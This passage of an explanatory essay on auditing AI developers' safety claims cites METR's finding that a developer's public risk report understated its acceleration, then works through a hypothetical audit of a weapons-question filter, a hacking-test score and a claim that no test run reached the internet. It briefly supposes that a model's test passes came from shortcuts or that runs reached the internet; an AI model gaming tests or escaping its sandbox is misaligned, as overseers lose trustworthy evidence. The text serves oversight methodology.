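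Giving reviewers more access doesn't always give readers more evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* relates that in November METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" how much the company's progress was accelerating. METR could tell because it had also seen the private version and other internal data. METR's own report was redacted too. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended those redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

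### Three conclusions for Larkfield

Larkfield's auditor could list what it took on trust, as METR does, and base the strength of its opinion on what evidence is missing, as accountants do. Suppose the auditor has tested the filter, and ten repeats of Brack's hacking test gave scores between 59% and 64%.

The claim about the current filter is **supported**:

> On 12 October 2026 we sent 200 weapons questions through the public service, and the filter's own blocking message appeared every time. We are 95% confident that the filter would let through no more than 1.5% of similar questions sent by the same route. This conclusion doesn't depend on past records. It no longer applies if anyone changes the filter or its threshold.

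The score is **supported with stated limits**:

> Ten repeats of Brack's 200 tasks gave scores consistent with the reported 62%. We relied on, but could not verify, Larkfield's statement that its saved model is the one Brack tested. We have not established how Brack ran its test or whether any passes came from shortcuts. The score should not be used as evidence that Brack followed its agreed procedure.

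For the internet claim, **no conclusion is possible**:

> We could not determine whether any of Brack's runs reached the internet. The transcripts no longer exist, and neither the invoices nor a repeat test can replace them. We found no evidence of a connection, but we had no means of detecting one. Larkfield should stop stating that no run reached the internet.

The third conclusion doesn't accuse Brack of anything, but Larkfield loses a claim it had been making to the public. That preserves most of the incentive behind the documentation rule, since no developer can keep the benefit of a safety claim once the evidence for it is gone. The auditor could use similar wording for the two-expert check, unless Osier's invoices showed that the amount billed couldn't have paid for it. The auditor should then report the invoices as evidence against the claim.
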